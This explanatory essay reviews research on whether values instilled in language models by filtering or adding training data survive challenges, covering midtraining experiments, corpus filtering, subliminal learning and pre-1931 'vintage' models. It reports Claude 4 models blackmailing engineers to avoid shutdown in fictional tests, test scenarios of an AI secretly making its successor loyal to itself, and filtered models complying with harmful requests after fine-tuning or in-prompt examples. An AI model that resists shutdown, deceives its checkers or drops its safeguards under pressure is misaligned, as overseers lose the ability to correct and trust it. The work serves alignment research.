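# Do values trained into an AI model last when contrary data was withheld?

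## What it means to install a value while withholding contrary data

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer people. Developers choose the text a model learns from, and their choice shapes both what the model knows and how it behaves. A developer who wants a model to put fairness above profit can add thousands of documents in which fairness comes first. The developer can also remove documents that make the case for profit, so that the model learns only one side of the question.

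Few researchers have directly tested whether a value acquired this way lasts once the model encounters the contrary data. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on closely related questions.

Here, a value is a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes or ways of acting over others, and it must show in choices as well as statements. Contrary data means examples, arguments or facts that count against the value or a belief it rests on. A model has restricted access to contrary data when the data is missing from its training text, from what it can look up while in use, or from both.

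### Why developers want this, and why it worries people

Much of what people have written about AI describes machines that lie, seize power or escape control, and language models learn from that writing. The fear is that a model comes to expect AI systems to behave badly, and then behaves badly itself when someone asks it to act as an AI system. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a research post of March 2026, uses the common name for this, self-fulfilling misalignment. (Misalignment is behaviour that goes against what the developers intended.)

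In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mostly to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think that outside the situations this training covered, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier about AI characters in dramatic stories, most likely from science fiction. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation.

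If bad expectations come from text, changing the text is an obvious thing to try, but the same method could instill bad values as well as good ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding documents about well-behaved AI, but grants that bad actors could use any technique of this sort to give models the values they prefer. Honest developers can also choose the wrong values or fail to instill the right ones, so a value that survives every challenge is good only if it was right to begin with. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, allows that a given model could end up with harmful values or mistaken views, and argues that people must be able to find and correct them.

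### How a model is trained, and where a value can get in

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training a family of models, so their work is a convenient case to follow.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining repeats the prediction task on a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens trained the model to handle long documents.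 The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example conversations, and training raises the probability of the desired reply y to a prompt x. It does this by minimising the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to that reply. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, for example by checking whether a sum is correct.

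The training stages take very different amounts of time. Training the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, took 56 days, with about 47 spent on everything up to the base model and about nine on post-training. Midtraining took a day and a half. This helps explain why so many of the experiments on values add the value at midtraining, since a research team can repeat that stage without repeating pretraining.

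A value can enter at any of these points. Tice and colleagues pretrained models from scratch, varying only the material about AI, and the resulting base models differed in how often they chose the misaligned action in a test scenario. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training and found that SFT generally sets the values a model expresses, while preference optimisation on standard datasets changes them little. The better and worse replies in those datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so comparing them teaches the model almost nothing about which values to express. The study did not cover pretraining, so it does not show that models have no values before SFT.

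There is good evidence that the values a model learns from fine-tuning depend on the documents it was trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two copies of one base model on different documents. One set attributed a list of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical supervised fine-tuning on the cheese preferences alone. The first favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second leaned towards pro-American positions in politics. Developers who want a particular value therefore tend to work on several stages of training. Anthropic uses its constitution at various stages, and Claude uses the document to write synthetic training data.

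### A value, a belief, a rule and a habit of speech

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a small fictional world in which a model dispatches trading ships. The model is given a list of five ships and one trade route, and must decide which ship to send. It might follow a charter of seven clauses based on egalitarian principles, or it might simply choose the cheapest crew. The crew that the charter favours costs about one and a half times as much on average.

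Suppose midtraining has taught the dispatcher model to put fair allocation above profit. It will also have picked up some beliefs, for instance that the charter exists and contains certain clauses. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so good enough evidence against it is a reason to drop it. A value is a standard that the dispatcher's choices are meant to bring the world into line with, so no fact refutes it directly. A fact can still undermine a value by removing a belief it rests on. If the dispatcher favours fair allocation because it believes this helps small ports stay open, evidence that they close anyway removes that reason. If it favours fair allocation for its own sake, the same evidence leaves the value unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues draw a similar line between questions of fact, such as "What is the current immigration rate?", and questions of judgement, such as whether to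 stop immigration.

A rule ties an action to a described situation, such as "never give one crew the same route twice running", and gives no guidance outside that situation. Someone who cares about fair allocation has something to go on even in cases that nobody wrote down. In its constitution, Anthropic prefers values and judgement to rules for roughly this reason, though it acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Teaching a rule might also install a value that nobody intended. Anthropic warns that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good, might generalise to being the sort of assistant that mainly protects itself.

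Training can also instill a habit of endorsing a value without a matching tendency to act on it. Baines and colleagues produced a dispatcher that mostly chose profit but endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as a dispatcher that followed it. In another of their experiments, the model's written reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word just before it picked the cheapest crew. Anyone who only asked these models about their values would have got the wrong answer. The problem extends beyond this toy world. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews evidence that models' choices in concrete scenarios differ from the values they endorse in the abstract, and reports that the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the model may answer "depends" or "equal". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) partly avoids this problem by requiring twenty models to carry out the tasks they choose.

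### What counts as contrary data, and where it can be missing

For the dispatcher, contrary data comes in three kinds:

- Opposing examples are records in which a dispatcher sends the cheapest crew although the charter favours another.
- Opposing arguments are texts that give reasons for putting profit first, for instance that a bankrupt shipping line serves nobody.
- Undermining facts leave the value itself alone and attack a belief it depends on, as with the small ports that die anyway.

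Different kinds of contrary data may have different effects. Someone could filter out every argument for profit but leave thousands of examples of profit-seeking in the corpus, or the reverse. Much of the material also supports neither value over the other. When the fairest crew is also the cheapest, sending it is consistent with both fairness and profit. Baines and colleagues call such examples ambiguous, and Li's cheese preferences are another case. A corpus without contrary data can therefore still be mostly ambiguous and provide little support for the intended value.

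A developer can try to keep contrary data out of the training corpus, out of what the model can look up in use, and out of later training, but has less control at each stage. The developer can filter the corpus before training starts, though never perfectly. A developer can also withhold a search tool, but a user can still paste the missing argument into the conversation. Later training is the hardest to control, especially once other people have the weights and can fine-tune the model on whatever they like. A capable model might also work out the case for profit from general economics without having read it anywhere. Withholding contrary data means the model encounters opposing arguments less often and later, but it probably can't keep them out entirely.

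### Two rival predictions

The entrenchment prediction is that a value never contested in training takes hold early and is then hard to change, because everything learned afterwards builds on it. Its theoretical support comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment*, in which Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when trained further. They call this elasticity, and found more of it in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Tice and colleagues infer that tendencies from early training may be difficult to overwrite, and their results give some support to this. They gave several models identical post-training. With a system prompt requesting good behaviour, the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action in 9% of scenarios, compared with 34% for the model pretrained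 without those documents.

However, elasticity protects only values learned in pretraining, and it works against those a developer adds afterwards. The model that scored 9% also kept its good behaviour, but it had trained on unfiltered text, including the usual stories about dangerous machines, so contrary data had not been withheld from it.

The brittleness prediction is that a value nobody has ever challenged gives way at the first challenge. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar prediction about values that are merely imposed, which it says "can crack under pressure", and it expects values that their holder has examined and endorsed to be sturdier. This is a conjecture by analogy with people, whose unchallenged beliefs psychologists have studied for decades. Baines and colleagues measured how often their dispatcher followed its charter when charter and profit conflicted. After midtraining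 on the charter and fine-tuning on 8,192 ambiguous examples, it did so in 90% of cases. When they replaced 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%.

The large drop shows that a value from midtraining can be weak, but not that withholding the case for profit made it weak. Testing that would require a second dispatcher whose midtraining documents included that case, and it might have dropped just as far.

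A value can also fade when later training doesn't contradict it. OpenAI midtrained one copy of a model on stories of well-behaved AI and another on stories of misbehaving AI, then trained both in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which didn't argue for or against anything in the stories. Afterwards, the two models still differed somewhat on questions close to the midtraining documents, but the difference had mostly disappeared on more realistic tests.

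### What a fair experiment would compare

Both predictions are about a difference between models trained with contrary data and models trained without it, so a test must apply the same challenge to both kinds of model.

| Contrary data in training? | No later challenge | Challenge in conversation | Challenge by further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (withheld) | How often the model picks the fair crew when nobody objects | A user presents the case for profit, which is new to the model | Fine-tuning supplies the model's first examples of choosing profit |
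| Yes (included) | The same measure, for a model that trained on both sides | A user presents a case of a kind the model has trained on | Fine-tuning adds more examples of a kind already in the corpus |

Scores in the top row should fall further under challenge than scores in the bottom row if brittleness is right, but not if entrenchment is right.

Each row also needs a control model, with the same training except for the value. Persistence is then the share of the original difference that survives the challenge:

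persistence = (T₁ − C₁) / (T₀ − C₀)

T is the rate at which the trained model picks the fair crew, C is the same rate for its control, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the challenge. In a hypothetical example, the trained model drops from 90% to 50% while the control drops from 30% to 20%. The difference between them shrinks from 60 points to 30, so persistence is one half. If we looked only at the trained model, we would attribute its whole 40-point drop to a weakening of the value, but the control dropped 10 points even though it never had the value.

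Adding a control for each row gives four models before any challenge. Tice and colleagues trained all four for values about AI behaviour, using filtered and unfiltered text, each with and without the added documents. When the documents were included, filtering made little difference to how the models behaved. The two predictions concern whether this is still true after a challenge.

The choice of control also matters. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents they filtered out with others from the same corpus to keep both corpora the same size. Baines and colleagues trained their control on an equal amount of unrelated text. OpenAI's baseline skipped midtraining altogether. On the chat tests, the model trained on stories of good behavior and the model trained on stories of misbehavior both did as well as the baseline or better, so the first model's scores are not evidence that depicting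 good behavior helped. OpenAI suggests that documents of either sort may have made the topic more prominent to the model. A good control would therefore train on text about the same subject that takes no side.

The strength of the challenge should also vary, since one strong enough to remove the value from every model would hide any difference between the rows. The whole comparison should be run several times from different random starting points. Li and colleagues did four runs for their main results, using only midtraining and fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues pretrained from scratch and could not repeat their runs, because each model took about 20,000 processor-hours.

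## Filtering contrary material out of the training corpus

To withhold contrary data, a developer first has to find it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered a corpus of about 410 million documents in *Deep Ignorance*. That is far more than people could read, so the filtering has to be done by software, which misses some documents it should catch and discards some harmless ones.

O'Brien filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon, so that experiment concerns knowledge rather than values. Tice and colleagues, including O'Brien, filtered out writing about AI and measured how the resulting models chose between good and bad behaviour. Both teams trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining.

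### Building a filter

Researchers first define the material they want to remove and gather labelled examples to test that definition against. Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed intelligent machines or other non-human beings in conflict with people. O'Brien and colleagues took their examples from an existing benchmark that already separated 24,453 weapons-related papers from 66,360 papers on ordinary biology.

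A value is harder to filter out than either of these. Suppose someone wants to remove arguments for profit from the ship dispatcher's corpus. Articles for and against profit use the same words about crews and costs, so the filter has to classify texts by position as well as topic.

Flagging documents with a blocklist of words and phrases takes the least compute of any method. Tice's blocklist removes any document that contains certain terms: fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical terms such as "large language models". It also removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous", anywhere in its text. The researchers wrote the list by hand.

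O'Brien's team had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the weapons-related papers and then check each term a second time. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in those weapons-related papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the team treated any document containing two or more of them as suspect.

A second stage can use a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the target material. O'Brien's team trained theirs on 198,184 labelled documents. Some were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and news articles, because dangerous material on the web doesn't always look like a scientific paper. To save computation, the classifier read only documents that the blocklist had flagged. The team set its threshold very low, so a single passage scoring above 0.0105,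 or about 1%, was enough to remove the whole document. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

Researchers then have to replace the removed text so that the filtered model trains on as much text as the unfiltered one. Tice's team used random documents from the rest of the corpus, so their filtered model trained on 453.5 billion distinct tokens, with some repeated to reach 500 billion. O'Brien's team used documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in the corpus roughly constant.

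Tice's filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI along with the frightening kind, and the random replacements did not restore any of it. The experiment therefore compares a model trained on a lot of writing about AI with one trained on very little. A model trained only on the favourable writing would be closer to what a developer gets by withholding contrary data.

The last step is to check the filter for errors. Recall is the share of target documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are targets. O'Brien's blocklist had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and 44% once the test included ordinary web pages, so on its own it discards roughly one harmless document for every harmful one.

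Tice's team designed their blocklist to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The removed text included part of a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on professional networking, but in which a speaker also remarks that humans would be in permanent conflict with any equally intelligent species. Filtering did little damage to general ability. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

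### How much gets through

The filter caught all 230 test examples, but its recall on new documents is probably lower because the researchers built the blocklist to pass that test. Even if the examples had been a fresh random sample, a filter that misses 1.3% of its targets would have about a 5% chance of catching all of them.

Suppose, then, that the true recall is 99%. The amount of target text left in the corpus is

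missed = F × p × (1 − r) / r

where F is the number of flagged tokens, p is the precision and r is the recall. The filter flagged 9.30% of 500 billion tokens, which is 46.5 billion. If every flagged token really was target material (p = 1), about 0.47 billion tokens of it got through. If only half of them were, the figure is about 0.23 billion.

Elsewhere in the same study, Tice's team added 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents to pretraining, more than ten times the amount left after filtering. When these documents showed AI systems misbehaving, they raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on one set of questions and left it at 40% on another. This modest effect suggests that the material left after filtering hardly matters.

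But the timing and concentration of the text made a big difference. When the researchers added 0.5 billion tokens of the same kind of document, about as much text as slips through in the example, but all during midtraining, misaligned choices on the first set of questions rose to 67%. Leftovers scattered through pretraining should have much less effect, because they make up only about one token in a thousand and aren't written to match the test questions, as the synthetic documents were. Still, a developer who won't filter every stage of training strictly should probably be strictest with the later ones.

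### What filtering did to the models' choices

To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 scenarios based on texts about AI safety: 2,671 from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from a textbook. Each scenario offers an AI two actions, and the bad one usually brings an advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it adopt the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals and deceive the people who check it.

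Because the models were base models, the researchers told the model in each prompt it was an AI, described the scenario, listed the two actions as (A) and (B), and ended the prompt with "Answer: (" so that the next token would be the model's choice. On a companion set of personality questions in the same format, they counted whichever letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They asked every scenario question in four wordings, each with the options in both orders, and averaged the eight results.

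| Source of the questions | Misaligned choices, unfiltered model | Misaligned choices, filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and podcasts | 45% | 31% |
| Textbook | 40% | 22% |

Filtering therefore changed the models' choices, and by a similar amount on both sets. (Adding documents about well-behaved AI changed them more, and identical post-training later narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models.)

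The comparison may be flawed because small models tend to favour an option for its position. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% after averaging over both orders, whatever its values were. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias, which could have pushed its score up towards 50% and exaggerated the gap. The effect was probably small, because the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time on most prompts. If position determined a fifth of a model's answers, it would pick the first option about 60% of the time. If it then chose the misaligned action in 31% of the rest, it would score 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31%, or about 35%, which is still ten points below the unfiltered model.

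The filtered model's 31% is well below the 50% that guessing would produce, so it must have picked up some preference for decent behaviour from text that had little to do with AI. However, its answers on the personality questions were closer to random than the unfiltered model's. It also scored higher on traits such as psychopathy, which the researchers attributed to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. Removing the bad examples seems to have weakened a bad expectation without creating a clear good one.

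The team trained each model only once, so their reported error ranges of one or two points reflect differences between prompts, not between training runs.

### Knowledge is easier to withhold

O'Brien and colleagues have much stronger evidence that the effect of filtering can last, but their evidence is about knowledge, and the result does not necessarily apply to values.

The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without being shown the question. They also ran a version that leaves the options out of the prompt and counts as the model's answer the option with the highest probability as a continuation, after adjusting for length. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

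| Filter | Weapons-related biology, options shown | Weapons-related biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier added at midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models were close to guessing, and they had lost little or no general ability.

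The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on weapons-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, but the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these, trains a model so that its internal activity is scrambled when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

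O'Brien's team doubt that 10,000 steps would stop a determined attacker, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get, because building the benchmark and its training papers cost more than $200,000.

Filtering did not stop a model from using the withheld information when it appeared in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together.

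The researchers also added false documents to the filtered corpus to see whether teaching the model wrong biology would protect it better than filtering alone. It did not, and the model often scored slightly higher. The researchers suspect that the added documents made the model more familiar with the subject, which helped it exploit clues in the questions. They also think that because each document was corrupted separately, the model never formed a coherent false belief.

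Values probably behave differently from technical knowledge. A model that has never read about a laboratory technique has to learn it detail by detail. The dispatcher can already find the cheapest crew, because it can read the prices. It lacks only a preference for choosing that crew, and 164 opposing examples were enough to make the charter-trained dispatcher abandon its charter in most conflicts. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but 164 examples is far less data than the 300 million tokens used in the other experiment.

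O'Brien's team make a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the corpus but fails for propensities, such as following a particular set of principles. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained, one on ordinary text and one on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. Both had been fine-tuned as assistants. The team gave each model 250 harmful requests and scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and competently the model complied.

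| Challenge | Ordinary text | Filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Prompt containing examples of compliance | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights on harmful replies | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The filtered model behaved better than the ordinary model until someone challenged it. Then it did worse in conversation and no better under fine-tuning. This matches the brittleness prediction, and refusing to help with harm is much closer to a value than knowing virology is. But the comparison covers only one pair of small models, and the researchers warn against assuming that large ones behave the same way.

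### How withheld content comes back

Even if a filter removes every document that states a fact, the remaining documents may include many that each imply a small part of it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could piece together such a fact by fine-tuning them on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No training document named the hidden city, but the model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer questions about it, without being shown the distances again or reasoning step by step. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns. However, the study used models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and today's are far more capable, so those failures offer little reassurance.

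This experiment was about facts, but something similar can happen with behaviour. Training a model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in others, which is called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned their models on subtly harmful medical advice, and the filtered model was as susceptible as the others. Although it had read very little about misbehaving AI systems, it answered a general question about gender roles by saying that men should make most of the decisions. Its training corpus still contained plenty of text about people behaving badly, and the model could generalise from that.

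Traits can also get past a filter through data that contains no hints a person could recognise. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than before. The lists contained nothing about cats, so no blocklist or classifier that looks for meaning could have caught the trait.

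Cloud's team did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, a limit that matters a great deal for filtering. The effect seems to depend on the two models having nearly the same weights, so that learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes the student more like the teacher in other ways.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it is more fragile still. LoRA is a cheap kind of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

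W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, the rank r limits the number of independent directions in the addition, and α sets its strength. In open models, the trait transferred best at medium ranks, less well at very low or very high ones, and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

The effect also depended on context. One student, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model, learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers at the best rank when tested with the same system prompt used in training, and in 13% when tested without a system prompt, compared with 9% before this training. OpenAI's models also show subliminal learning, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation holds there because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

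If they are right, subliminal learning poses little threat to a filtered pretraining corpus, because pretraining adjusts every weight and most of the text comes from people or unrelated models. The synthetic documents in Tice's study came from other model families, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini. The risk is greater when one copy of a model writes the fine-tuning data for another copy. Filtering can't make that data safe, but generating it with a model from a different family probably would.

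### Is withholding futile?

Some people would object that filtering only delays the problem. A capable model can work out, without reading science fiction, that a machine cannot finish its task once someone switches it off. The better the model reasons, the sooner it will work out what its developers left out. *Connecting the Dots* supports this objection, as does the fact that O'Brien's filtered models easily used facts from a prompt.

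The reply is that filtering can target a model's expectations about its own behaviour without removing knowledge. Tice and colleagues call these expectations the alignment prior, meaning the range of good and bad behaviour a base model draws from when someone asks it to play a particular character. A model could work out that an AI might resist shutdown without expecting to do so itself, much as an accountant can see how to embezzle money without being inclined to.

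The design of Tice's test gives this reply some support. Every question spells out the misaligned action, often with a reason for taking it. The filtered model therefore did not have to come up with the action itself, and it still chose it less often than the unfiltered model did. But these were small models answering with a single letter. A stronger model that reasons at length might accept the argument for the misaligned action, and a weaker expectation would not necessarily stop it from acting on that argument.

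The reply also does not cover cases where developers want the model to stay ignorant. Tice's team think developers may still want to filter out detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because a model that had read them might realise when someone was watching. The objection still holds here, since a model that works out the monitoring for itself has the knowledge the filter was meant to withhold. Values that rest on a belief are vulnerable in the same way. If the dispatcher favours fair allocation only because it thinks this keeps small ports open, it could learn from ordinary shipping records that the ports close anyway, even if its developers had removed every article that said so.

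## What models trained on one-sided text come to value

Some models are trained only on text from before a certain date, so their training data lacks facts and arguments first written down later. Researchers build these historical models, also called vintage models, to study the past or to test whether a model can anticipate later discoveries. Nobody selected the text to teach a particular value, so these models are a useful contrast with deliberate filtering. Most of the evidence about them concerns knowledge, and only a little concerns moral judgement.

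In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of them in books from Harvard's library. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three much smaller Polish models, the largest with 349 million weights, on about 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918. Most of the documents are issues of newspapers and magazines.

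A cutoff date removes contrary data unevenly. Talkie's corpus can't include a study from 1960 on whether executions deter murder, but people were already arguing against the death penalty and for votes for women long before 1931. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models represent English writing from 1831 to 1930, gives an example of disagreement within the period. A British colonial report of 1882 credits the politician Thomas Macaulay with turning Indian education towards English. An Indian nationalist countered in a 1922 history that Indians had founded a Western-style college long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A model trained on writing from that century is exposed to both sides of many disputes and mainly lacks information about what happened afterwards.

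### How later text gets in

Later text is hard to keep out because the dates on old documents are unreliable. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM when Czechoslovakia was founded, and it correctly answered 1918, five years after its training data's cutoff. They traced the likely source to a series of reports on American mineral resources. The catalogue gave the whole series the date of its first volume, 1882, so the later volumes passed the filter.

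Talkie's developers scored each document on its short word sequences to catch text from after 1930. An earlier version with 7 billion weights still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Kocur searched the Polish corpus for words such as "gestapo" and "hitler", after reading samples to see which words were really modern. "Stalin", for example, appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. This search and the removal of duplicates took out 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the text. A word search can't find a later document that uses only older words. Later translations of old works still got through, and Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the remaining text is from after 1918.

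One way to measure leakage is to see how well a model predicts descriptions of events from different decades. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −ln P(description) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

P is the probability the model gives to the whole description, so a higher score means the model predicted it less well. Levine's team scored talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. The scores rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo's team did the same with 2,344 events from Wikipedia and added a modern model for comparison. The modern model's scores stayed fairly flat across the decades, so later events aren't simply harder to predict.

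The average could rise despite individual leaks, so Luo's team also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The strict score requires the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed score requires only the detail.

| Model | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, relaxed | Events after cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
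| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The leakage figures are small, but these models also fail to recall most events from their own period, so comparing the two recall rates is fairer. On the relaxed score, TypewriterLM recalls later events about 3% as often as events from its own period, and talkie a little under 2%.

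These tests all check for facts. Luo's team warn that later social values may also have leaked in, and that these are much harder to detect because someone has to elicit and judge particular answers. One of their examples shows how a model can learn a value along with a fact. An early version of TypewriterLM knew of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 and stated that it had "expanded freedom of choice". The source was probably a congressional journal that began in 1789, which presumably supplied both the date and the approval.

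A leak doesn't always affect a model's answers, though. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about a second world war, replied that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The same model knows some details of that war. This is only one answer, and it expresses a belief rather than a value, but it suggests that a few stray documents can leave a model's general outlook unchanged.

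Modern values can also enter after pretraining. Levine's team first fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its replies, trained it towards the higher-rated ones, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo's team limited training replies to words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". That should keep out modern vocabulary and probably many modern opinions.

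### Moral verdicts from a 1930 model

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, come closest to measuring what such a model values. They wanted to know whether talking to talkie would change people's views of the past, so they needed its opinions on moral questions. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences on subjects such as contraception, married women's paid work and same-sex relations. Each model gave a one-word judgement and then a reason. The researchers sampled 25 answers per sentence and generally kept one that agreed with the majority.

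Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie's chosen answers called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" and interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences disturb marital harmony. The answers were split on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children.

The researchers looked for contested subjects, and drew four of the twelve from a list of questions on which public opinion had moved furthest, so ten out of twelve doesn't estimate how often the two models disagree about morality in general. In 94 of 300 early attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side. The researchers then restricted it to two possible verdicts, so some of the contrast comes from how they asked.

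They also compared talkie's answers with the oldest available polls, which date from the mid-1930s to 1969. The answers matched the majority on five of the eight comparable questions. Coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time, so the check provides almost no evidence that talkie represents public opinion in its period. Opinion may also have shifted before the polls began, and the people who wrote for publication were not a representative sample of the public.

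It is also unclear how much of talkie's outlook came from the old text alone. One appendix of the paper describes the model as instruction-tuned, while another says it had no instruction tuning. If the researchers used the tuned version, Claude's ratings may already have changed talkie's verdicts.

### Prejudice in the Polish models

Kocur's models reproduce some of the antisemitism of their sources. Prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the model with 107 million weights continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The largest model wrote something closer to a population report, with invented figures that contradicted each other. The prompt's wording makes this kind of text likely, so the result shows only that the models can produce it.

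To find out how often prejudice appears unprompted, Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three (about 9%) to be prejudiced, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 24%. That implies that roughly one in 90 of all the continuations was prejudiced, with a range from about one in 250 to one in 33.

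Kocur relies on this small hand count because automatic judging gave inconsistent results. Five modern language models applied the same written criterion to a slightly earlier set of 301 continuations and labelled between 6.3% and 39.9% of them prejudiced. Without a modern Polish model's score on the same prompts, we also can't tell how much of the prejudice is due to the age of the text.

### Writing like the past without sharing its views

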